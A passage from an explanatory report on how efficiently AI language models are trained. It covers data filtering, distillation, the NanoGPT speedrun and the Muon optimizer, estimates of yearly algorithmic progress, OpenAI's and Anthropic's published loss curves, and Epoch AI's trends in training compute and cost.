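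Mixture-of-experts models reduce training costs by less than they reduce computation, because the chips must also communicate with each other. According to Nvidia, frontier developers have converged on these models, and communication increasingly limits how efficiently they can train them.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data fixed in their experiments, whereas Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model with every combination. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected from scrapes of the whole web as likely to improve a model.

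All the models had the same tokenizer and context length. Patel and Han searched for the best balance of parameters and tokens at each of five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and compared how much compute the old and new versions needed to reach the same score.

| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10^19 FLOP |
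|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 |
| Both together | about 15 |

The last figure is their joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, compounded over six years. It is about a third of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give, a shortfall similar to the one in the ablation study.

The ranking of datasets depends on the tests used. The Pile, a broad collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, appeared worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English web prose. Different datasets could have ranked higher on tests of coding or mathematics.

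Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was to make larger training runs possible, and they warn against concluding that it mattered little. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish and memory can run out. Changes that prevent these failures may save almost no computation at 10^19 FLOP, where the older methods still work.

Some of the gain from data may also come from using it better. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach compared the original GPT-2 XL with a 2024 replication by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy matched the original's score on a common-sense test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, while the original used an estimated 100 billion tokens. But the original run probably went through a small dataset about ten times, which wasted compute. Gundlach suspects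 that better text, with the amount held constant, accounted for only a 2- to 4-fold gain in the years between the two runs.

### Filtering at larger scales

A typical filtering pipeline removes non-English pages, repetitive pages and pages that lack common English words. It then deletes duplicates and keeps the pages that a quality classifier scores highly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied such filters to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The mildest filter kept about half the text, and the full pipeline kept 2.1%.

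Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss with it than with any of the five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better with it than with four of the five.

The likely reason is that strict filtering leaves little text, so a long training run has to repeat it many times and the model learns less from each pass. Low-quality text also harms larger models less. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, and a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough reached a lower loss in most cases. The shuffled documents still contained some information about which words occur together.

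Developers still have reason to filter their data now. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens and predicted that training on a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat training on the output of one standard filter only at about 10^30 FLOP. That is roughly 170,000 times the compute of the illustrative run. But looser filters may become worthwhile much earlier, and the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured on small models could shrink in large ones.

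### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can also use one model to produce training material for another. Synthetic data is text that a model generates, such as explanations or worked problems. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token gives the student more information per example than training on only the token that came next in a text.

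Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which preserved 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation can therefore reproduce an existing capability with little additional compute, but a developer at the frontier has to train the original model first.

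In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) credits better data with most of the measured progress in training efficiency. According to Epoch AI, part of Millidge's argument is that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but doubts that better data explains all of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, so their 12-fold gain leaves out a method that the leading companies use widely.

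### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of the combined effect of many small improvements. Contestants race to train a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They publish their code.

METR (2026) counted 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists some of the changes, including rotary position encoding, shorter attention windows, extra connections between layers and an FP8 output layer.

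Most of the speedup came from existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations and 1.6 to inventions. Almost all of the speedup came from performing fewer operations. Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, partly because the starting code was already fast.

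In July 2026, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled labour, or roughly $2,500. On the illustrative $8.3 million run, a 1% improvement would save $83,000, many times the cost of the labour, if it carried over to that scale.

Many of the improvements may not carry over to larger runs. The contest's starting run took under 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/600,000 of the illustrative run, and contestants can tune their code for one model size, dataset and target loss. Gundlach reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks not to scale. But the gains looked only slightly smaller on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because the dataset is fixed, the record includes no gains from better data.

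Karpathy's replications of the largest GPT-2 model use better data. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model to match it fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold reduction. Gundlach estimates that hardware price-performance improved roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which would leave about a 60-fold reduction from methods, data and better use of chips.

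### Muon at larger scales

The speedrun's best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer since used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. While AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately, Muon adjusts the update to a weight matrix as a whole. It uses extra matrix multiplications to make the matrix change by a similar amount in every direction, instead of mainly in the few directions that dominate the gradient.

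Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage lasts as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers and found that the speedup of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady advantage of about 1.4-fold, provided that researchers adjusted both the learning rate and the weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at each step) for model size. When they adjusted only one, the advantage fell quickly.

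*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a 1.55-fold saving in compute for Muon and a 2.01-fold saving for a modified version, counting only the operations in the model. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested small models and found that AdamW did better on language tasks when compared by training time, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimizer. This overhead should matter less in large runs, since the extra work at each step does not grow with the number of tokens in a batch.

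### Why gains that grow with scale favour large developers

A method with a constant multiplier of 2 halves the compute every developer needs. A scale-dependent method saves a larger share for developers with more compute. According to the fitted curves, the multiplier from switching from LSTMs to transformers is about six times as large for a developer with 10^22 FLOP as for a developer with 10^20 FLOP.

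The steeper curve also makes a lead in compute more valuable after everyone has switched to transformers. A developer with 100 times as much compute as a rival would have a 27% lower reducible loss (the part above the 1.9 floor) if both used LSTMs, and a 35% lower one if both used transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have made training at 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times more efficient over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected under Moore's law. Small developers can gain more from methods whose advantage shrinks with scale, such as strict data filtering.

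Scale dependence also complicates any claim about how fast methods are improving. Suppose developers train ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, and this design is always twice as efficient as a dense transformer. Their methods have not improved relative to a dense transformer since they adopted the design, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, only because the training runs keep getting larger.

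Large developers also have a better chance of finding such methods. The transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest runs, and a future design could have no advantage in small tests, in which case only a developer that can afford large experiments would discover that it works.

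## How fast pretraining efficiency improves

Most studies of past models find that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but their estimates of the rate vary widely. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the published estimates for pretraining. Including their margins of error, the estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If chip prices didn't change, a developer could match the result of the illustrative $8.3 million run a year later for about $7.5 million at the lowest rate, or $28,000 at the highest.

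The range is so wide partly because researchers have to rely on models that other people trained. They need each model's release date, training compute and score on some measure of capability. Many developers do not disclose their compute. Most tests also become too easy within a few years, so models from different periods rarely have scores on the same test.

### Fitting a formula to past models

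One approach is to fit a statistical model that relates loss to size, data and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to the Chinchilla formula. In the letters used earlier, their version reads

L = E + (P/N^p)·e^(−at) + (Q/D^q)·e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b set how quickly better methods shrink the penalties for limited model size and limited training. After t years, a model with N parameters performs as well as an older design with N·e^(at/p) parameters. This effective model size doubles every T_N = (p/a)·ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every T_D = (q/b)·ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

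1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective model size doubled every 21 months and effective data every 14 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

The researchers fitted the formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. They used losses on two sets of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Most of the losses came from about 200 published papers, and the researchers evaluated another 25 models themselves. They then compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses.

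By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a 1.4-fold improvement each year. Even so, growth in training compute contributed more than better algorithms did to the improvement in language models over the period.

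Under the preferred formula, progress gives small and large runs the same percentage saving. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time, as they would if a new design scaled better than an old one. These versions predicted the left-out models almost as well. The historical data are therefore not enough to tell whether progress came from a steady stream of improvements or from a few changes, such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

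### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed score

In the other approach, researchers choose a level of capability, find the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. This approach doesn't require a formula for loss.

Suppose the cheapest model to reach a certain exam score took 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2023, 2×10^23 a year later and 5×10^22 a year after that. The compute required fell 20-fold in two years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If one unusually efficient model had reached the score with 10^22 FLOP at the end of the period, that single model would have more than doubled the estimate, to 10-fold a year.

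According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open image-recognition models in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than the original had. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

Estimates for language models are much noisier. Many of the trend lines are fitted to only a few models, and some imply a fall of 30,000-fold a year or more. Ho's essay treats these as outliers and gives more weight to the median across many capability levels.

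Researchers can also estimate efficiency gains by comparing two models trained with about the same compute. Gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The scores of other GPT models indicate how much extra compute such a gain would normally require. On that basis, efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year.

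### When some labs have better methods than others

Both approaches can give wrong estimates because developers differ in the quality of their methods and data. The researcher Parker Whitfill raised this objection to one of Anson Ho's papers, which modelled software quality as a function of the date alone and so assumed that every lab's methods are equally good at any given time.

To see how the bias arises, suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score, and that a year of better methods adds another 10. Software progress is then 10-fold a year. Suppose also that a lab with ten times as much compute as a rival has better methods, so its model scores 20 points higher in the same year. A researcher who assumes the two labs' methods are equally good will conclude that ten times the compute is worth 20 points. The year's 10-point gain will then look like only a 3.2-fold improvement.

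The bias can also make progress look faster than it is. If the lab with less compute has the better methods, its model might score only 5 points lower. Ten times the compute then seems to add just 5 points, so the year's 10-point gain looks like a 100-fold improvement in efficiency.

Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated. If growth is exponential, a rate nine times slower would reduce a 10-fold yearly gain to about 1.3-fold. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods and individual case studies support this.

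The table compares estimates from several kinds of evidence. The rate for Patel and Han is based on the combined gain from newer data and newer methods, about 15-fold over six years, which is smaller than the product of the two separate gains. The rate for Gundlach and colleagues is based on their reconstructed 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed |
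|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small models trained with methods and data from 2019 to 2025, joint gain | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments extrapolated to frontier scale | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | formula fitted to losses from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Epoch AI | gpt-oss-20b compared with GPT-3 | 2× to 5× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's overall judgment, 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

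Ho's overall figure is higher partly because it covers all training compute, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The other estimates mostly leave out improvements in that stage, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Ho presents the 10-fold figure as a best guess that could easily change.

The estimate of 10-fold a year may also be too high. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so progress at that rate would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency, although both are transformers with many features in common. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain part of that, but Ho doubts that they explain all of it. Developers may also tune models for well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

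### Catching up with an old capability

The savings from matching an existing model at lower cost may differ greatly from the savings in training a new best model. A developer that wants to match an existing model can learn from published methods, train on text that a stronger model generated, or distil that model directly. The first developer to reach a new capability has no model with that capability to learn from.

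Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score helps estimate how soon smaller companies, or people with harmful aims, could afford a capability that only one company has now. The resulting rate overstates how much cheaper new capabilities become for the leading developer.

Scale-dependent methods have the opposite effect, because smaller runs can reach old capabilities as models improve, and these methods save less in smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate works out at only 1.35-fold a year for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with 2.1-fold at frontier scale. A frontier developer can therefore gain more from the same inventions, even though it has fewer shortcuts, so neither rate is a safe substitute for the other.

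Part of the catching up may also happen within a single company. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, reached a clearly lower pretraining loss than the company's other models of the time. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 later reached about the same loss. If GPT-5.5 took less compute, OpenAI had made pretraining more efficient without improving on its best loss. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to check this.

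### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI released the first long record of pretraining loss at a leading company. Pachocki published it to support a proposal that AI companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the record would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

The 13 base models run from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the models of late 2026. In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted the models' losses with two straight lines joined at the date that gave the best fit. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model.

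| Period | Fall in log-perplexity per year | Equivalent fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2% |
| After February 2026 | 0.156 | 14% |

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first, but that ratio depends on how the trend is drawn. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

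The early trend is nearly flat. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the finished models had improved greatly. Reasoning and other later training accounted for nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the internal model that METR left out of its fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

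### What a faster fall implies about compute

Loss should normally fall more slowly as models improve. In the scaling law L = E + A·(mC)^(−α), mC is effective compute, the product of training compute and the multiplier for better methods. If effective compute grows steadily, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ α × (L − E) × g

where g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The term L − E is the part of the loss that more compute can still remove. As that part shrinks, so does the yearly fall.

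Suppose the removable loss is 0.4, effective compute grows fivefold a year and α is 0.15. The removable loss then shrinks by about 21% a year, so loss falls by 0.086 in the first year, 0.067 in the second and 0.053 in the third. To keep loss falling at a constant speed, a developer would have to increase effective compute by a larger factor every year.

If α and E stayed the same, a sevenfold acceleration therefore implies that g, the growth rate of effective compute, rose more than sevenfold, because L − E was smaller in the later period. The doubling time of effective compute would have fallen by the same factor. With the lowest ratio in METR's updated range, that factor is at least four.

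The actual growth rate is much harder to infer, because it depends on how much of the loss is irreducible. OpenAI's published losses for its 2024 and early 2025 models were mostly around 0.90. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow in a year to produce each of METR's two trends, with a starting loss of 0.90 and α kept at 0.15.

| Irreducible loss, E | Growth for a fall of 0.022 | Growth for a fall of 0.156 |
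|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3.6× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 27× |
| 0.7 | 2.2× | about 24,000× |

The last figure is so large because a fall of 0.156 would remove most of the remaining 0.2. Nobody has published an estimate of E for OpenAI's test code, so the data fit almost any of these growth rates. The rates also depend on α. With no irreducible loss and the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law, the faster trend would require 45-fold growth instead of 3.6-fold.

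The loss record also does not separate C from m, because a larger run and a better method both lower the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two. If several models fell on one smooth curve, more compute would be enough to explain their losses. A newer model that fell well below the curve would be evidence of better methods or data.

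Developers' choices about model size also make efficiency gains harder to measure. Patel and Han write that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for their size. This results in a higher loss for the same compute. If a company returns to larger models, its loss can drop sharply even though its methods are no better.

### A delayed jump in run size

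The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the change. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart.

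gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for one such run, or for several that overlapped.

The scaling law suggests that catching up alone could explain the fall. Assume α is 0.15, E is 0.7 and OpenAI's loss was 0.90 when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. If its effective compute had then grown fivefold a year, as fast as the industry's raw compute alone, its loss would have fallen by about 0.12 by November 2026. METR's faster trend produces almost exactly the same fall between February and November 2026. With a lower E, steady growth would have produced a larger fall than OpenAI achieved.

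If this account is right, the average over the whole period should predict future progress better than either slope. Across the two trends, loss fell by about 0.19 in four years, or just under 0.05 a year. Loss should also fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its spare capacity and its backlog of research. If it keeps falling at the 2026 rate for another year or two, a one-time catch-up would be a poor explanation.

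Better methods are also part of this explanation. When a company first applies two years of research in a large run, the loss can drop suddenly, even if researchers made the improvements at a steady pace. A model's release date is therefore weak evidence of when its developer became more efficient.

### Research done with AI

A more consequential possibility is that AI systems now speed up the research itself. AI models write code and run experiments at the leading companies. Many past improvements in pretraining data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, an observation Patel and Han credit to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Each candidate dataset needs only a test run and a score. If AI help were the main cause, loss could keep falling at the faster rate, or even faster, as the models improve.

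The direct evidence is limited. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports on a separate METR study, which found that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence for this.

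The writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the Anthropic result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's capability scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to help from AI. Anthropic had no such speedup until late 2025. Each company therefore had one speedup of similar size, and large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused Anthropic's, as it did OpenAI's.

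This argument can't explain OpenAI's loss record, since reinforcement learning doesn't change a base model's loss. But it weakens the best supporting evidence that AI help has already made development much faster. For now, the delayed-jump explanation fits what outsiders know about OpenAI's schedule, but how much AI-assisted research has contributed is still unmeasured.

### Problems with the measurement

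Some of the apparent acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz cautions that the data may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well.

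If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, correcting for this would lower the losses of all the newer models by 5%. The early trend would steepen from 0.022 to about 0.036 a year, and the later one would flatten slightly to 0.148. The ratio of the later trend to the early one would fall from seven to about four. The tokenizer change could therefore make the period before 2026 look too flat, but it could not produce the sharp fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

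The test text is another possible source of error. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. A small sample matters less when every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. But the results can still be misleading if newer models are especially good at the kind of code in the sample.

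Ord has also criticised the choice of code as test material. Developers now emphasise code more in training, which lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving a model's predictions elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that this matters little. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* scored open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores correlated strongly. But Ivanov tested models from other developers, so the result does not rule out a shift towards code at OpenAI.

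### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December 2026, provides a partial check. The curve runs from the first Claude model to the company's most capable internal system. Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this if OpenAI's sharp acceleration was mostly a recovery from a weak period, but that recovery would not explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic.

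Larger runs may not explain this. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, far less than outsiders had assumed. That limit is about 17 times the compute of the illustrative run. Faisal concludes that better algorithms improved Anthropic's models more than extra compute did. The disclosure supports this view but doesn't prove it, because compute could still have grown quickly below that limit.

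### Progress that loss does not show

Loss is a poor measure of the total gain in efficiency because it doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan gives the example of models with nearly the same loss but very different capabilities. Faisal gives the figures, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
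|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, gained 15.5 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either of them but scored worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

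A METR research note of 5 December uses a similar idea to explain why capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. That skill can improve test results even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress could therefore have come mainly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, without a break in the combined trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and such notes receive less review than its full reports.

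Ivanov estimated how much progress is not captured by loss, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula explained about 90% of the variation in scores.

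Among models with the same log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with the same log-perplexity improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently between pretraining and later stages.

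Even so, the result suggests that a measure based on loss can miss around half of the progress in finished models. The 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss covers only pretraining, so it is not a forecast of how quickly the total cost of building a reasoning model will fall.

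## Trends in training compute and spending

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown much faster than the price per operation has fallen, so spending on these runs has risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, collects the institute's main estimates. The table adds run length and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's separate analyses.

| Trend | Growth per year | 90% interval | Period |
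|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 4× to 6× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | not given | not given |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× | since 2023 |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.5× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | not given | since 2024 |

At these rates, the illustrative run would grow from 6×10^24 to 1.5×10^26 FLOP in two years, and its cost would rise from $8.3 million to about $102 million.

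### How the compute trend is fitted

To estimate the growth of training compute, researchers take the largest models at each date, plot the logarithm of their compute against release date, and fit a straight line whose slope gives the yearly growth factor. In 2024, Epoch AI applied this method to the ten language models with the most compute at each date, using data up to May of that year. The best fit had a bend around mid-2020, after which compute grew 5.0-fold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3). Growth was faster before the bend because early language models used far less compute than the largest AI systems of other kinds and were catching up with them.

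The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models count as the frontier. For the largest AI models of every kind, growth since 2018 was 4.2-fold a year. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, lowered the estimate to 3.3-fold. The 2024 analysis therefore recommended a range of four- to fivefold a year.

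The institute also tested the range of fourfold to fivefold annual growth on individual models. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If compute had grown fourfold a year from that point, the largest model would have taken 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. With fivefold growth, it would have taken 3×10^25. The institute estimates that GPT-4 took 2×10^25.

### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

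Few leading companies now publish how much compute they use to train their models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, describes three ways to estimate it.

The most reliable is to count operations with the 6ND rule or a layer-by-layer version of it, which requires the number of parameters and training tokens. The second starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

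OpenAI disclosed only that training iGPT-L, its 2020 image model, took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. A V100 can do 1.25×10^14 FP16 operations a second, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, the run used 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The guide gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization in large runs, so this assumption alone rarely causes a large error.

When even the hardware is unknown, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. They fit curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then use them to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. In a 2025 snapshot of its data, Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

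Estimating a model's training compute from its test scores is risky because better methods also raise scores. If a company's methods are twice as efficient as those of the comparison models, its model will appear to have taken twice as much compute as it did. The estimates for the leading models of 2024 limited this error by using only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can cause a similar error.

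### How large the errors may be

The database gives each record one of three confidence labels, each meant to represent a 90% interval. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. GPT-4's estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP is labeled "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training time, so its interval runs from about 6×10^23 to 6×10^26 FLOP.

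Errors of this size can distort a comparison of two models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, estimated compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If the GPT-4 estimate is three times too high, the true rate was 3.0-fold a year, and if it is three times too low, the rate was 6.7-fold. A trend fitted to dozens of models is more reliable because independent errors partly cancel. However, heavy reliance on test scores could skew the estimates for all the recent models in the same direction, and fitting a trend to more of them would not remove that error.

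The figures for 2026 are especially uncertain. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of December 2023, took an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from that level would give about 6×10^27 FLOP by December 2026, more than 60 times Anthropic's 10^26 figure.

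Other companies may have trained much larger models than Anthropic, so this does not refute the trend. But the fivefold rate is well supported only up to early 2025, and the largest runs may have grown more slowly since then.

### Checking compute against cost

The compute and cost figures together imply how fast operations became cheaper:

5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43

A dollar spent on training therefore bought about 1.43 times as many operations each year as the year before. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 1.49-fold a year, or 1.45-fold without adjusting prices for inflation. These figures are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons.

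The implied gain is uncertain partly because the intervals are wide. It is 1.14-fold if compute grew fourfold a year and 1.71-fold if compute grew sixfold. The choice of cost series matters even more. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an older estimate of 2.4-fold growth in cost, which would imply a 2.1-fold gain.

The two trends also cover different periods, with the compute trend starting in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Chip price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A company that trained a model in early 2024 would therefore have seen almost none of the average gain. New chips also take time to install, which delays their effect on training costs.

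The two calculations also cover different costs. The chip figure counts only the chips' purchase price, while the full cost of a run also includes servers, networking and electricity, and depends on utilization. If those other costs fall more slowly than chip prices, a developer saves less than the chip trend suggests.

Finally, the compute and cost figures may share data. If the newer cost estimates, like the older ones, multiply chip-hours by hardware prices, then dividing compute by cost mostly gives the price-performance of the chips that developers used. The check can reveal a serious inconsistency but can't independently confirm either growth rate.

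### Where number formats enter

The compute series counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. The institute's estimation guide does not adjust for number format, and it counts integer operations in place of floating-point ones for older models that used integer arithmetic. Training in INT8 or FP8 therefore lowers the cost of compute without changing the measured amount.

The table compares the effects of 8-bit arithmetic and a better method on the illustrative run. The 8-bit row assumes the 1.54-fold speedup calculated earlier, and the last row assumes a method with a compute multiplier of 3.

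| Version of the run, with similar capability | Training compute | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
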